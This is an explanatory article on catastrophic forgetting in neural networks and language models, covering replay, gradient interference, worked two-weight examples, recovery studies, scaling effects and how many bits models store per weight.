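# Storing the training data versus learning continually: what AI models retain and what they forget

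## What can a learning system keep: its data, its weights or both?

Developers of an artificial neural network have to decide what to do with the examples it learns from. In offline training, they keep the full collection, called the corpus, and draw on it in mixed order for as long as training lasts. Companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this way. A network can instead learn from a stream whose content changes over time. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning step by step from such a stream, adding to old knowledge without overwriting it. Online learning usually means the stricter case in which the network trains on each example only once, as it arrives.

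The choice matters because a network that trains on something new tends to quickly lose much of what it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A developer who kept the old data can train the network on it again, but otherwise has to rely on whatever the network retains.

### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A network's behavior depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. A language model has billions of them. Given a stretch of text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how poor that prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

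Training lowers the loss in small moves called gradient steps. The training program takes a batch of examples, works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce the loss on that batch, and shifts all the weights slightly that way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ; batch)

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient (how steeply the loss changes with each weight) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The formula contains no term for earlier batches. A step improves the model on the current batch, but it can also help or harm the model's other abilities, because they all share the same weights.

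Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge and varied corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as sample conversations. The developer then deploys the model, normally with frozen weights. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as the news outlet Transformer explained in *Teaching AI to learn* (2026). The company may, however, save the conversation and add it to the training corpus for a later model.

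### Four places to hold the past

| Store | Exact or lossy? | Who can read it? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored corpus | Exact | Developers and the training program | Any time, as long as the files exist |
| Replay buffer | Exact for the examples it holds, nothing for the rest | The training program | During training |
| Weights | Lossy | The model, in every computation; people only indirectly, by testing the model | During training and use |
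| External memory | Exact for whole documents, lossy for notes and summaries | The model, and people too if it is text | During use |

A replay buffer is a small sample from earlier training that the training program mixes into new batches. *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most common version stores some of the original inputs, such as images. These buffers are mostly used for training, and the network does not use them when it makes a prediction.

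Weights differ from stored data because training uses examples to adjust the weights instead of saving the examples in them. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) analyzes learning procedures in which each example slightly changes a set of parameters, and that change is "the only residue of the example." Some passages do survive word for word in a language model's weights, but there is no index for looking them up.

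External memory lets a frozen model appear to remember its user. According to Transformer, Claude stores chat information in a separate database and refers to it as it would to an attached file. Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes other forms: retrieved documents, notes that the model writes, and stored activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing a text. All of them have to fit into the limited amount of text or activations that a model can process at one time. Stored activations have a further weakness if the model keeps training. Millidge's *Continual Learning Explains Interesting Phenomena in Human Memory* (2025) points out that memories written in a learner's internal code go out of date as the code changes. Plain text should remain usable for longer, because the words stay the same while the model changes.

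### One document, two kinds of training

Suppose a web page describes the 2019 repair of a harbor lighthouse. In offline training, the developer's software downloads the page, stores it with billions of others and shuffles them into a random order. Each batch mixes unrelated documents, and the model might take one gradient step on the lighthouse page, a recipe, some Python code and a Portuguese news story together. The page stays on disk, so the developer can train on it again, in a second pass or for the next model, or delete it if it turns out to be wrong.

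In online learning, the model receives the page about harbors on the day it is published, along with whatever else came out that day. The model takes a gradient step on the page, computed as before, and the system then discards the page unless it keeps it in a small replay buffer. If the next month's data is all about football, none of that month's steps will involve harbors, and any of them may erase some of what the model learned from the page.

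So the learning rule is identical and the surroundings differ. Van de Ven and colleagues have a notation that makes this precise. Suppose the data come from several underlying kinds, or tasks, and D_t is the distribution of examples of kind t. The example at step n then comes from the mixture

Σ_t π_t(n) D_t

where π_t(n) is the probability that it belongs to kind t. Shuffled offline training keeps every π_t constant from the first step to the last. In the textbook continual learning problem, one π_t equals 1 for a while, then drops to 0 for good as the next task takes over. Real streams lie in between, with proportions that drift.

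### Why shuffling works like replay

Keeping the mix of training data constant protects what a model has already learned. If 2% of a corpus is Portuguese, a batch of 1,000 passages will contain about 20 in Portuguese throughout training. If a step on Python code damages the model's Portuguese, the loss on the Portuguese passages in the following batches rises, and the gradient repairs the damage. If the same corpus is sorted by language, with Portuguese first, the later batches contain no Portuguese to repair the damage, even though the texts and the number of steps are the same. Van de Ven and colleagues make the related point that the same network can learn two tasks if training interleaves them but forget the first if they come in sequence, which means that a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting.

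Large pretraining runs mostly do not use replay in the strict sense, which repeats old examples, because their corpora are so big that a run gets through most documents about once. The run uses the lighthouse page for one training step and does not repeat it. Other pages on lighthouses and harbors help the model retain general knowledge, but if no other document gives the date of this particular job, later training won't refresh that date. Distributional replay is a useful name for training on fresh samples from the same source as the old data instead of repeating the same examples. It leaves rare material vulnerable to forgetting, and Lampinen argues that larger language models learn more than small ones partly because they better retain rare structures until the next time one comes up.

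An experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can keep old skills without any of the old training data. A small language model learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the current model, had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed those examples into the new training data. This is called self-generated replay because the examples come from the model and not from the original source, and it is closely related to distributional replay. Arithmetic is a favorable case, though, because any new addition problem exercises the same rule, whereas a date that appeared on only one page about lighthouses can't be restored by training on other pages about them.

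The training data changes over time even in offline training. Each stage of building a language model mixes its own data well, but the proportions change abruptly between pretraining and fine-tuning. Lampinen observes that training in stages would not work if language models suffered severe interference at every shift. This is good evidence against total collapse, but smaller losses could still occur, and finding them takes measurement.

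### Measuring what a model has forgotten

The basic measurement is simple. Test the model on old data, train it on new data, then test it on the old data again:

forgetting = L_old(after) − L_old(before)

L_old is the average loss on the old data. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls from about 13.5% to 10%. Forgetting is the increase in this loss, or the drop in accuracy if accuracy is the measure.

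A measure of forgetting means little alone, since a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new. *When to Review* (2026), on the further pretraining of language models, therefore scores a model on a weighted combination of its results on old and new data, with the balance set by a parameter λ between 0 and 1. It also treats the makeup of each batch as the main thing a developer controls. Naive continual pretraining uses the entire batch for the new corpus, while replay reserves part of it for the old one.

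Measured forgetting also depends on the test data. Testing a model on documents from the old corpus shows whether it has lost particular facts and phrasings, while unseen documents of the same kind measure general skill, which may remain after the model forgets those details.

A network can fail a test and still retain some of what it learned. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s measured forgetting in two ways, which French (1999) reviews in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. Exact recall measures whether the network still produces the right output. "Savings," which goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, measures how much training the network needs to relearn the old material. Networks that failed completely on exact recall could often relearn the material very quickly, though later work found cases of more severe loss.

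### Where the problem came from

Researchers knew early on that new training would disturb old learning, but they expected the effect to be mild. Van de Ven and colleagues trace this expectation to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors suggested that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989. According to French, they trained a network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it got them all right, then on the 17 facts involving two. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

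They also gave the network a test from human psychology in which people learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones. People forget the first list gradually and still recall more than half of it once they have mastered the second. The network had lost virtually all of the first list before it got a single pair from the second list right. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reported the same rapid loss of well-learned items in those models.

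One remedy for forgetting, experience replay, came from reinforcement learning. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, worked with simulated agents that had to find food and avoid enemies by trial and error. The standard algorithms used each experience once and threw it away. Lin thought this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as injuries, harm the agent. Lin's agents instead stored each experience as a record of four items (the situation, the action, the resulting situation and the reward) and presented the records to the learning algorithm repeatedly. The aim was to speed up learning, not yet to prevent forgetting. Lin warned that old experiences can do harm if the rules of the environment change, and that replaying one experience too often is misleading. An agent that replays a single lucky escape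 many times will learn to treat a dangerous action as safe. To save time and memory, Lin's agents replayed only recent experiences.

In a 1995 paper, McClelland and colleagues built a theory of the brain around the forgetting problem, starting with evidence from amnesia. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus and nearby tissue, a patient known as HM could not form new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the surgery, but kept older ones. Experiments on rats showed a similar pattern. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance, while later damage had much less effect. Memories apparently depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually become independent of it.

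McClelland and colleagues argue that a brain needs two learning systems because no single learning rate allows it to both extract general patterns and remember individual events. A single weight w can track the average of a quantity x through the update w ← w + ε(x − w). The newest example contributes a share ε of the result, and an example from k updates earlier contributes ε(1 − ε)^k. With ε at 0.5, half of the estimate comes from the latest event, so it fluctuates widely. With ε at 0.01, the estimate settles close to the true average, but any single event contributes at most 1% and is effectively lost. In their theory, the hippocampus records events quickly and then reinstates them, partly during sleep, so that the slow-learning cortex absorbs them gradually among its other experiences.

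They illustrated the benefit with a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, the network learned more slowly but lost very little of its old knowledge.

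Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) updated the theory. Dharshan Kumaran, then a neuroscientist at DeepMind, told R&D World that the theory had inspired parts of the company's networks that learned to play video games such as *Breakout*. These networks kept recent play in a buffer and replayed it in mixed order. This resembles the brain only loosely because, as Hayes and colleagues note, most artificial buffers keep raw inputs, whereas the brain replays highly processed versions of them.

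People sometimes learn better when tasks are not interleaved. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues had people sort pictures of trees by two different rules. Those who practiced one rule at a time for long stretches did better on a later mixed test than those who mixed the two rules throughout practice. In later work, McClelland linked the damage in networks more specifically to rapid learning of information that is inconsistent with what the network already knows, such as the fact that penguins are birds that cannot fly.

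## Why does new training overwrite old knowledge, and is that knowledge erased?

Old and new knowledge share the same weights, so a single training step on new data can damage the old knowledge, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### What one training step does to the old loss

Suppose a model has learned some old data and now takes one gradient step on new data. Call the gradient of the loss on the old data g_old and the gradient on the new data g_new. The step moves the weights by −η g_new. For a small step, any loss changes by its own gradient times the movement, summed over all the weights, which gives

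L_old(after) − L_old(before) ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product g_old · g_new multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the gradients mostly agree on which way to move the weights, the product is positive, and a small training step on the new data also lowers the old loss. If they mostly disagree, the product is negative and the old loss rises. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the first case transfer and the second interference. The product is the same whichever gradient comes first, so if training on one example interferes with another, the reverse is also true. If the gradients are at right angles, the product is zero, and a small step on one example leaves the other's loss almost unchanged.

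Most training programs rescale the raw gradient before using it to update the model. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives a version of the formula that covers this rescaling, where the old loss changes by about −η (g_old · u) for any update direction u. The optimizer, the program that turns gradients into updates, can therefore cause additional forgetting.

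The formula also leaves out terms proportional to η², which matter most when training switches to new data. A model that has just mastered the old data is at a low point of the old loss, where g_old is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no forgetting. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, give an exact version that uses the old gradient at some point partway along the step. As the weights leave the low point, the old gradient grows, and further steps on the new data tend to raise the old loss. How fast the gradient grows depends on the curvature of the old loss, so the same small movement raises the loss much more in a narrow valley than in a wide basin.

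### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. For an input (x₁, x₂) it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. Example A has input (1, 0) and target 1. Example B has input (1, 1) and target 0. The weights (1, −1) fit both examples exactly, so the model has enough capacity for both.

Training on A alone until the error is gone changes only w₁, because the second value of A's input is zero. The weights become (1, 0), and the model wrongly predicts 1 for B. Training next on B alone lowers both weights equally, because B's gradient is the same for each, until they sum to zero at (0.5, −0.5). The model now predicts B correctly, but its prediction for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

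Training on B starts at (1, 0), where A's gradient is zero and B's is (2, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.8, −0.2) and raises A's loss from 0 to 0.04, all of it from the η² term. There, A's gradient is (−0.4, 0) and B's is (1.2, 1.2), so their dot product is −0.48. The formula gives a rise of 0.048 in A's loss for the next step, but the true rise is 0.062 because of the η² term.

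Now alternate between the two examples:

| After training on | Weights | Prediction for A (target 1) | Prediction for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Each round of training on A then B halves the error on A. If the error is e at the start of a round, the weights are (1 − e, −(1 − e)). Training on A raises w₁ by e, to 1. The model then predicts e for B, and training on B removes this by lowering each weight by e/2. The weights end at (1 − e/2, −(1 − e/2)), with an error of e/2 on A. With enough rounds, the weights get arbitrarily close to (1, −1), but only because training keeps returning to A.

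Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out the general theory for linear models like this one. Gradient descent that runs until it fits the current task ends at the fitting weights nearest to where it started. From (1, 0), the nearest weights that fit B are (0.5, −0.5). The weights (1, −1) also fit B, but they are farther away, and training on B alone gives no reason to end there. When training alternates between two inputs, each round through both multiplies the distance to the shared solution by cos² θ, where θ is the angle between the inputs. Here θ is 45°, so each round halves the distance.

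After one round, forgetting is greatest when the angle between tasks is 45°, and there is none at 0° or 90°. After many rounds, it is greatest when the tasks are nearly identical, because each round corrects so little. At 10°, a round removes only 3% of the remaining distance. Evron and colleagues also prove that a long sequence of tasks, each seen once, can make the model forget almost everything. If the same tasks recur in a fixed cycle or in random order, even the worst-case forgetting shrinks toward zero. These results assume a linear model and that one set of weights can solve all the tasks.

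Mirzadeh and colleagues compare a plain linear model with a model that has two linear layers. Both can compute exactly the same functions, but on two tasks the researchers constructed, the plain model forgets nothing and the layered one can forget. The amount of forgetting therefore depends on how gradient descent moves through the weights as well as on which functions the weights can represent.

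### Recovering what a network seems to have lost

After its first round, the small model is wrong about A but retains some of what it learned. It predicts 0.5, where an untrained model predicts 0, so it needs to move only half as far to relearn A, which is a small example of savings. A large network might retain much more knowledge even when it answers wrongly, and researchers have several ways to look for it.

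The most common way to test whether a network has kept old knowledge is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the network, feeds it examples of the old task, records the activations in some layer, and trains a simple linear classifier on them. If the classifier does well, the layer still separates the old categories, even if the network's own output no longer does.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports such a test on three image classifiers trained on one part of a dataset of small photographs and then on another. In one network, accuracy on the first part fell from 87% to 48%, and a linear model trained on the network's activations brought it back to 80%. In the other two, accuracy fell from 77% in one and 80% in the other to 59% in both, and the linear model came within about a percentage point of the original scores. A control with random features reached only 42% to 54%.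 The layers nearest the output were damaged most, and the successful linear models used activations from earlier layers.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an image model's score on its first task fell from 54.8% to 0.0% after later training. Training a new output layer on the first task's data, with the rest of the model frozen, brought the score back to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original. Guessing would have scored above zero, which suggests that the old output layer had stopped choosing the first task's categories.

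However, each of these recoveries uses labeled examples of the old task, which a developer who threw the data away doesn't have. They also can't fully separate memory from general skill. In the same 2026 experiments, the early layers distinguished the first task's categories better after the later training than when the network first learned them. The later tasks had evidently improved the network's vision, so a probe may "recover" some things that the network never learned from the old task.

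Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, measured both kinds of loss. They call a drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and a drop in the accuracy of a linear probe deep forgetting. Networks that started from pretrained weights showed almost no deep forgetting, even when the researchers replayed very little old data. Networks that started from random weights did show deep forgetting of old categories, but replaying a small amount of old data was enough to prevent it.

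Their theory also explains how the hidden remainder can disappear. Late in training on new categories without replay, updates affect only the directions that separate those categories, so traces of the old ones survive in the unused directions. But most training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The average trace of an old category is then multiplied by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, half of the trace would be gone after about 69,000 steps. Old knowledge can therefore be recoverable soon after the new training but gone after many more steps.

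### Forgetting that reverses itself

Probes test image classifiers well, but language models store facts, and the clearest evidence about those comes from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on biographies of invented people until it could recall every fact. For each kind of fact, such as a home town, they randomly split the possible answers into two lists, called red and blue here. Half of the people had red answers and half had blue ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people, all with blue answers, and never showed it the original people again.

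Recall of the red facts collapsed quickly, before the model had learned the new facts. Much of that recall came back while training continued on only the new people, but it then declined slowly and did not recover again. When the new people had answers from both lists, recall declined slowly without collapsing. Since no red fact appeared in the new training, the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

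The researchers traced this to a shared shift in the network's internal states. The states for different facts have a large part in common because home-town questions all have a similar form. Early in fine-tuning, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to push that common part toward blue answers, which affects old facts as much as new ones. Blue answers then outscore red ones for both old and new facts. Yet in a simplified version of the network, the correct answer for most red facts still ranked first among the red answers, even at the lowest point of the collapse.

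The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. If the common part grows, the part that identifies the individual fact must shrink. That does no harm while the model is still wrong about the new people. Once it has learned them one by one, the large common part interferes with identifying each fact. Further training on the new facts then reduces the common part, which brings back the red facts as a side effect. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting loss.

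Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the average change in the output scores across the old facts. The collapse vanished, and only the slow decline remained. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on new facts. They removed the largest component of the change in each weight matrix inside the network's layers, and this restored most of the old facts. Removing a random component of the same size did nothing.

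Further training alone brought the old facts back in OLMo when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly assigned employers. When the new facts were about the makers of real products, recall of the old facts kept falling. A product's type hints at its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't reverse it. The researchers note that whatever helps a model generalize to new facts may also keep the old ones hidden. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

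Models can also sometimes recover forgotten knowledge with little or no retraining on it. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples undid the forgetting in a language model, and other work in which changing the prompt was enough. Some small networks from the 1980s and 1990s regained forgotten associations when researchers trained them on unrelated ones.

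### "A Deafening Silence": damage that editing could not undo

The results so far suggest that a developer might repair a model after training by finding the shift and subtracting it. But when Han, Song and Park (2026) tried this on a different part of the network in *A Deafening Silence*, it failed almost completely.

One study trained open language models further on 40 million tokens of Korean, without replaying old data, to find which weights cause forgetting. It measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and computer code. It then repeated the training many times, each time freezing one group of weights at its original values. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes to those weights must have been causing it. This is a stronger test than checking which weights changed the most.

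The weights that stood out were in the output embeddings, which hold one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model scores a candidate next token by taking the dot product of that token's row with its current internal state. The forgetting was concentrated in the rows of tokens that rarely or never occur in the Korean text. For the five settings in which training was stable, the table below shows how much of the forgetting disappeared when the researchers froze the same number of weights in different places. In a sixth setting, which used a model with 160 million weights, training collapsed at the learning rate the researchers had chosen.

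| Model | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31% | 3% | 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 34% | −1% | 0% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37% | 0% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31% | −1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51% | shares one table with output | 12% |

Freezing the output rows did not slow the learning of Korean in any of the five, but freezing the more active weights in the rest of the network slowed it by 9% to 41%. In these experiments, then, much of the forgetting took place in different weights from most of the learning.

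Rows for absent tokens move because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1, so raising the right token's probability means lowering the others. If h is the internal state and p_t the probability that the model gives to token t, the gradient for that token's row is (p_t − 1)h when t is the right answer and p_t h when it isn't. Training on a Korean corpus therefore never raises the score of an English word that doesn't occur in it, and lowers that score by a tiny amount at every position in the text.

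With plain gradient descent these tiny pushes would hardly matter. But nearly all language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's average gradient, m, by a measure of its typical size, √v:

step = −η · m / (√v + ε)

When a gradient always has the same sign, m and √v are about equal, so the step is close to η however small the gradient is. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.01 and another has one ten thousand times smaller, 0.000001. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, Adam moves both by almost the full learning rate. Han and colleagues found that the rows of absent tokens drift in this steady way. They then raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output table only. In the example, raising ε this way cuts the step for the smaller gradient to about 1% of the learning rate and barely changes the other step. In the experiments, it removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings,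 with models of 410 million to 12 billion weights, and caused little or no loss of new learning.

The same change did little once training was over. The drift of the absent rows lies mostly along one shared direction, which accounted for 66% to 81% of it in three models. Subtracting the best-performing proportion of that shared drift reversed only 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting, and subtracting all of it damaged the model's Korean. Han and colleagues explain that the rest of the change in those rows had come to compensate for the drift along the shared direction. When they removed that remainder instead, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

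In one of the recoveries described earlier, Palit and colleagues also removed one dominant direction, but they removed it from the layers inside the network and counted recalled facts. Han and colleagues edited the output table and measured the average loss on ordinary text. Neither group tried the other's edit. Han and colleagues also did not probe the inner layers or retrain the model on old text, so their figure of under 5% describes one kind of repair and leaves open how much knowledge survives. A model might still retain enough English to relearn it quickly, even if no simple subtraction restores it.

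Where the damage occurs also depends on the new data. For Pythia-410M, the share of old-text positions whose correct token was rare in the new corpus was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively, and the Korean increase means that the typical probability of the right token fell by almost half. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on English instructions, which introduce little new vocabulary, freezing the output table removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Most of the forgetting occurred in the middle of the network, where the same weights carry old and new knowledge and slowing them can also slow learning. Even in the Korean runs, freezing every output-table row whose token occurred fewer than 1,000 times left about 29% of the forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which trained at a lower learning rate in this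 test, and 50% to 62% in the other four stable models.

### Larger and pretrained models interfere less

Much of what people believed about forgetting came from small networks that started with random weights. Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field got scale wrong by training models, some with only a few layers, on long lists of tasks. Later experiments varied the size of the models.

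Mirzadeh and colleagues tested how widening image classifiers affects forgetting. A simple network learned to read handwritten digits at five successive rotations, from upright to 90°. Widening its layers from 32 units to 2,048 cut forgetting of the first task from 62 to 48 percentage points. Another network learned 20 groups of photographs in turn, and making it eight times wider cut forgetting of the first group from 42 to 31 points. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so they didn't forget less because they had learned less. Adding layers didn't help and sometimes hurt.

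The gradient formula helps explain this. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of different tasks and found that it moved closer to 90° as the networks got wider, which brings the dot product toward zero. In a space with very many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular. Gradients aren't random, but a larger network has more dimensions, which makes it easier for them to be nearly perpendicular. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) similarly found that larger networks reuse fewer of the units recruited during training on early data.

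Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with small artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. In one experiment, the comparison task appeared only once every 100 batches. They measured how closely the gradients from ordinary text aligned with the direction that the task used, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.10 in the model with 20 million weights, where it varied widely, and below 0.0001 in the model with a billion weights. Training on ordinary text kept pushing the small model back and forth along the task's direction but barely moved the large one. The larger models forgot less of the task between its appearances.

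Model size also affects forgetting through the magnitude of the gradients. Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that a common task can change the weights only through the part of the task the model hasn't yet learned. A large model learns its common material almost completely, so the gradients from that material become weak and do little harm to rare knowledge. A small model never learns it that completely, so its common tasks keep changing the same weights, and it repeatedly learns and forgets the rare task.

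*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares four robot models of different sizes that turn camera images and instructions into movements. All four started from random weights. The smallest, with about 17 million weights, had a forgetting score of 0.110. Enlarging only the part that processes images lowered the score to 0.026. A model with 250 million weights in its language and action parts scored −0.048, meaning that later training improved its performance on earlier tasks. With only four models, the comparison is at most suggestive evidence that larger models forget less.

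Pretraining also reduces forgetting. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021), a pretrained image network lost only about 7 percentage points on a sequence of similar tasks, roughly the same as a method that used replay, but it lost more when the tasks were diverse. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reviews this and related work, and reports that the advantage of pretrained models grows with their size. One proposed reason is that pretraining leaves a model in a flatter region of the loss, where the same movement of the weights raises the old loss by less (the curvature effect from the derivation).

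Flatness seems to affect forgetting independently of how good the model is. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with a method that seeks out flat regions. The flatter models had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss, but a better trade-off between learning new data and keeping the old. The benefit did not shrink as the models grew. *Forgetting in Language Models* adds that a high learning rate during pretraining, which tends to lead to flatter regions, reduces later forgetting, while a low rate is better during fine-tuning. Lowering the fine-tuning rate helps only up to a point, as the derivation would predict. Smaller steps shrink the η² terms, but reaching the same result takes proportionally more steps, and the effect of opposed gradients remains.

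In theory, an extremely wide network hardly changes its weights during training, and its forgetting can then be predicted mathematically. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested whether networks of practical width behave this way and found that their weights still changed a lot. Forgetting also increased when the networks were trained to high accuracy, because they had more accuracy to lose. Greater width reduces forgetting in practice, but probably for reasons other than the one this theory gives.

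Forgetting also depends on how much spare capacity a model has. *Forgetting in Language Models* compares models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, and the larger ones forgot less. A small model trained on a huge corpus has little capacity left, so it can hardly learn new material without losing some of the old.

The small-model experiments found the right mechanism, and small language models can still collapse. But the collapse carries over to large pretrained models less than the older work suggested. When the Pythia model with 160 million weights was trained on Korean at the learning rate that taught it the most, its loss on old data rose by 3.1, which divides the typical probability of the right token by about 22. The same 40 million tokens raised that loss by only about 0.1 in Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights.

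But part of that advantage comes from larger models seeing less new text relative to their size. Forty million tokens is very little for a model with 12 billion weights. In longer runs by Han and colleagues, loss on the old text kept rising between 40 million and 160 million tokens, from 0.24 to 0.31 above its starting point in the 6.9-billion model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the 12-billion model. By then the 6.9-billion model had seen about 0.023 new tokens per weight, close to the 0.028 at which the 1.4-billion model's loss had risen by 0.47, although the smaller model trained at a higher learning rate. The gap between these two models was more than fourfold at 40 million tokens, but it is about one and a half times at similar numbers of new tokens per weight. Han and colleagues conclude that forgetting at this scale is delayed rather than absent.

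## How much does a model retain when the whole corpus is kept?

Keeping the whole corpus doesn't give the model an exact memory of it. Years later, a developer can open a stored page about a lighthouse and find the exact date of a repair, but the model trained on that page has only its weights. The developer sets the number of weights before training, and it stays the same whether the model trains on a million documents or ten billion.

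### How many bits fit in a weight

It is hard to measure how much a model has memorized from ordinary text, because it can also get answers right through general skill. For example, it may correctly complete a sum it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704 bits.

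The measurement treats the model as a compression program. A model that predicts the next token well needs fewer bits to encode a text, and the number it needs is its loss on the text, added up over all tokens and expressed in base-2 logarithms. For N strings, the amount stored is therefore

stored bits = 704 N − (bits the trained model still needs to encode the N strings)

A model trained on few strings stores all of them. As the researchers add more, the total amount stored rises, then levels off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million weights reached about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. The average across 16 model shapes was 3.5 bits per weight, and Morris and colleagues estimate about 3.6 overall. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.8. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to pack the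 strings.

Other methods give lower numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured facts instead of strings. They trained models only on short English biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Models with between 1 million and 500 million weights stored about 2 bits of these facts per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. By this measure, storing 10 million people, at about 52 bits each including the name, takes a model with nearly 300 million weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated only about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers that had to learn randomly assigned labels.

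There is no universal constant for the number of bits a model can store per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts that the model can recall, while Morris and colleagues count any saving in the encoding of a string. The estimate also depends on training time. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits required 1,000 appearances of every fact, and it fell to about 1 bit with 100 appearances. But all the estimates are within a factor of five of each other, and in each kind of experiment capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

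### Dividing the capacity by the corpus

Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits per training token, or one bit for every 520 tokens.

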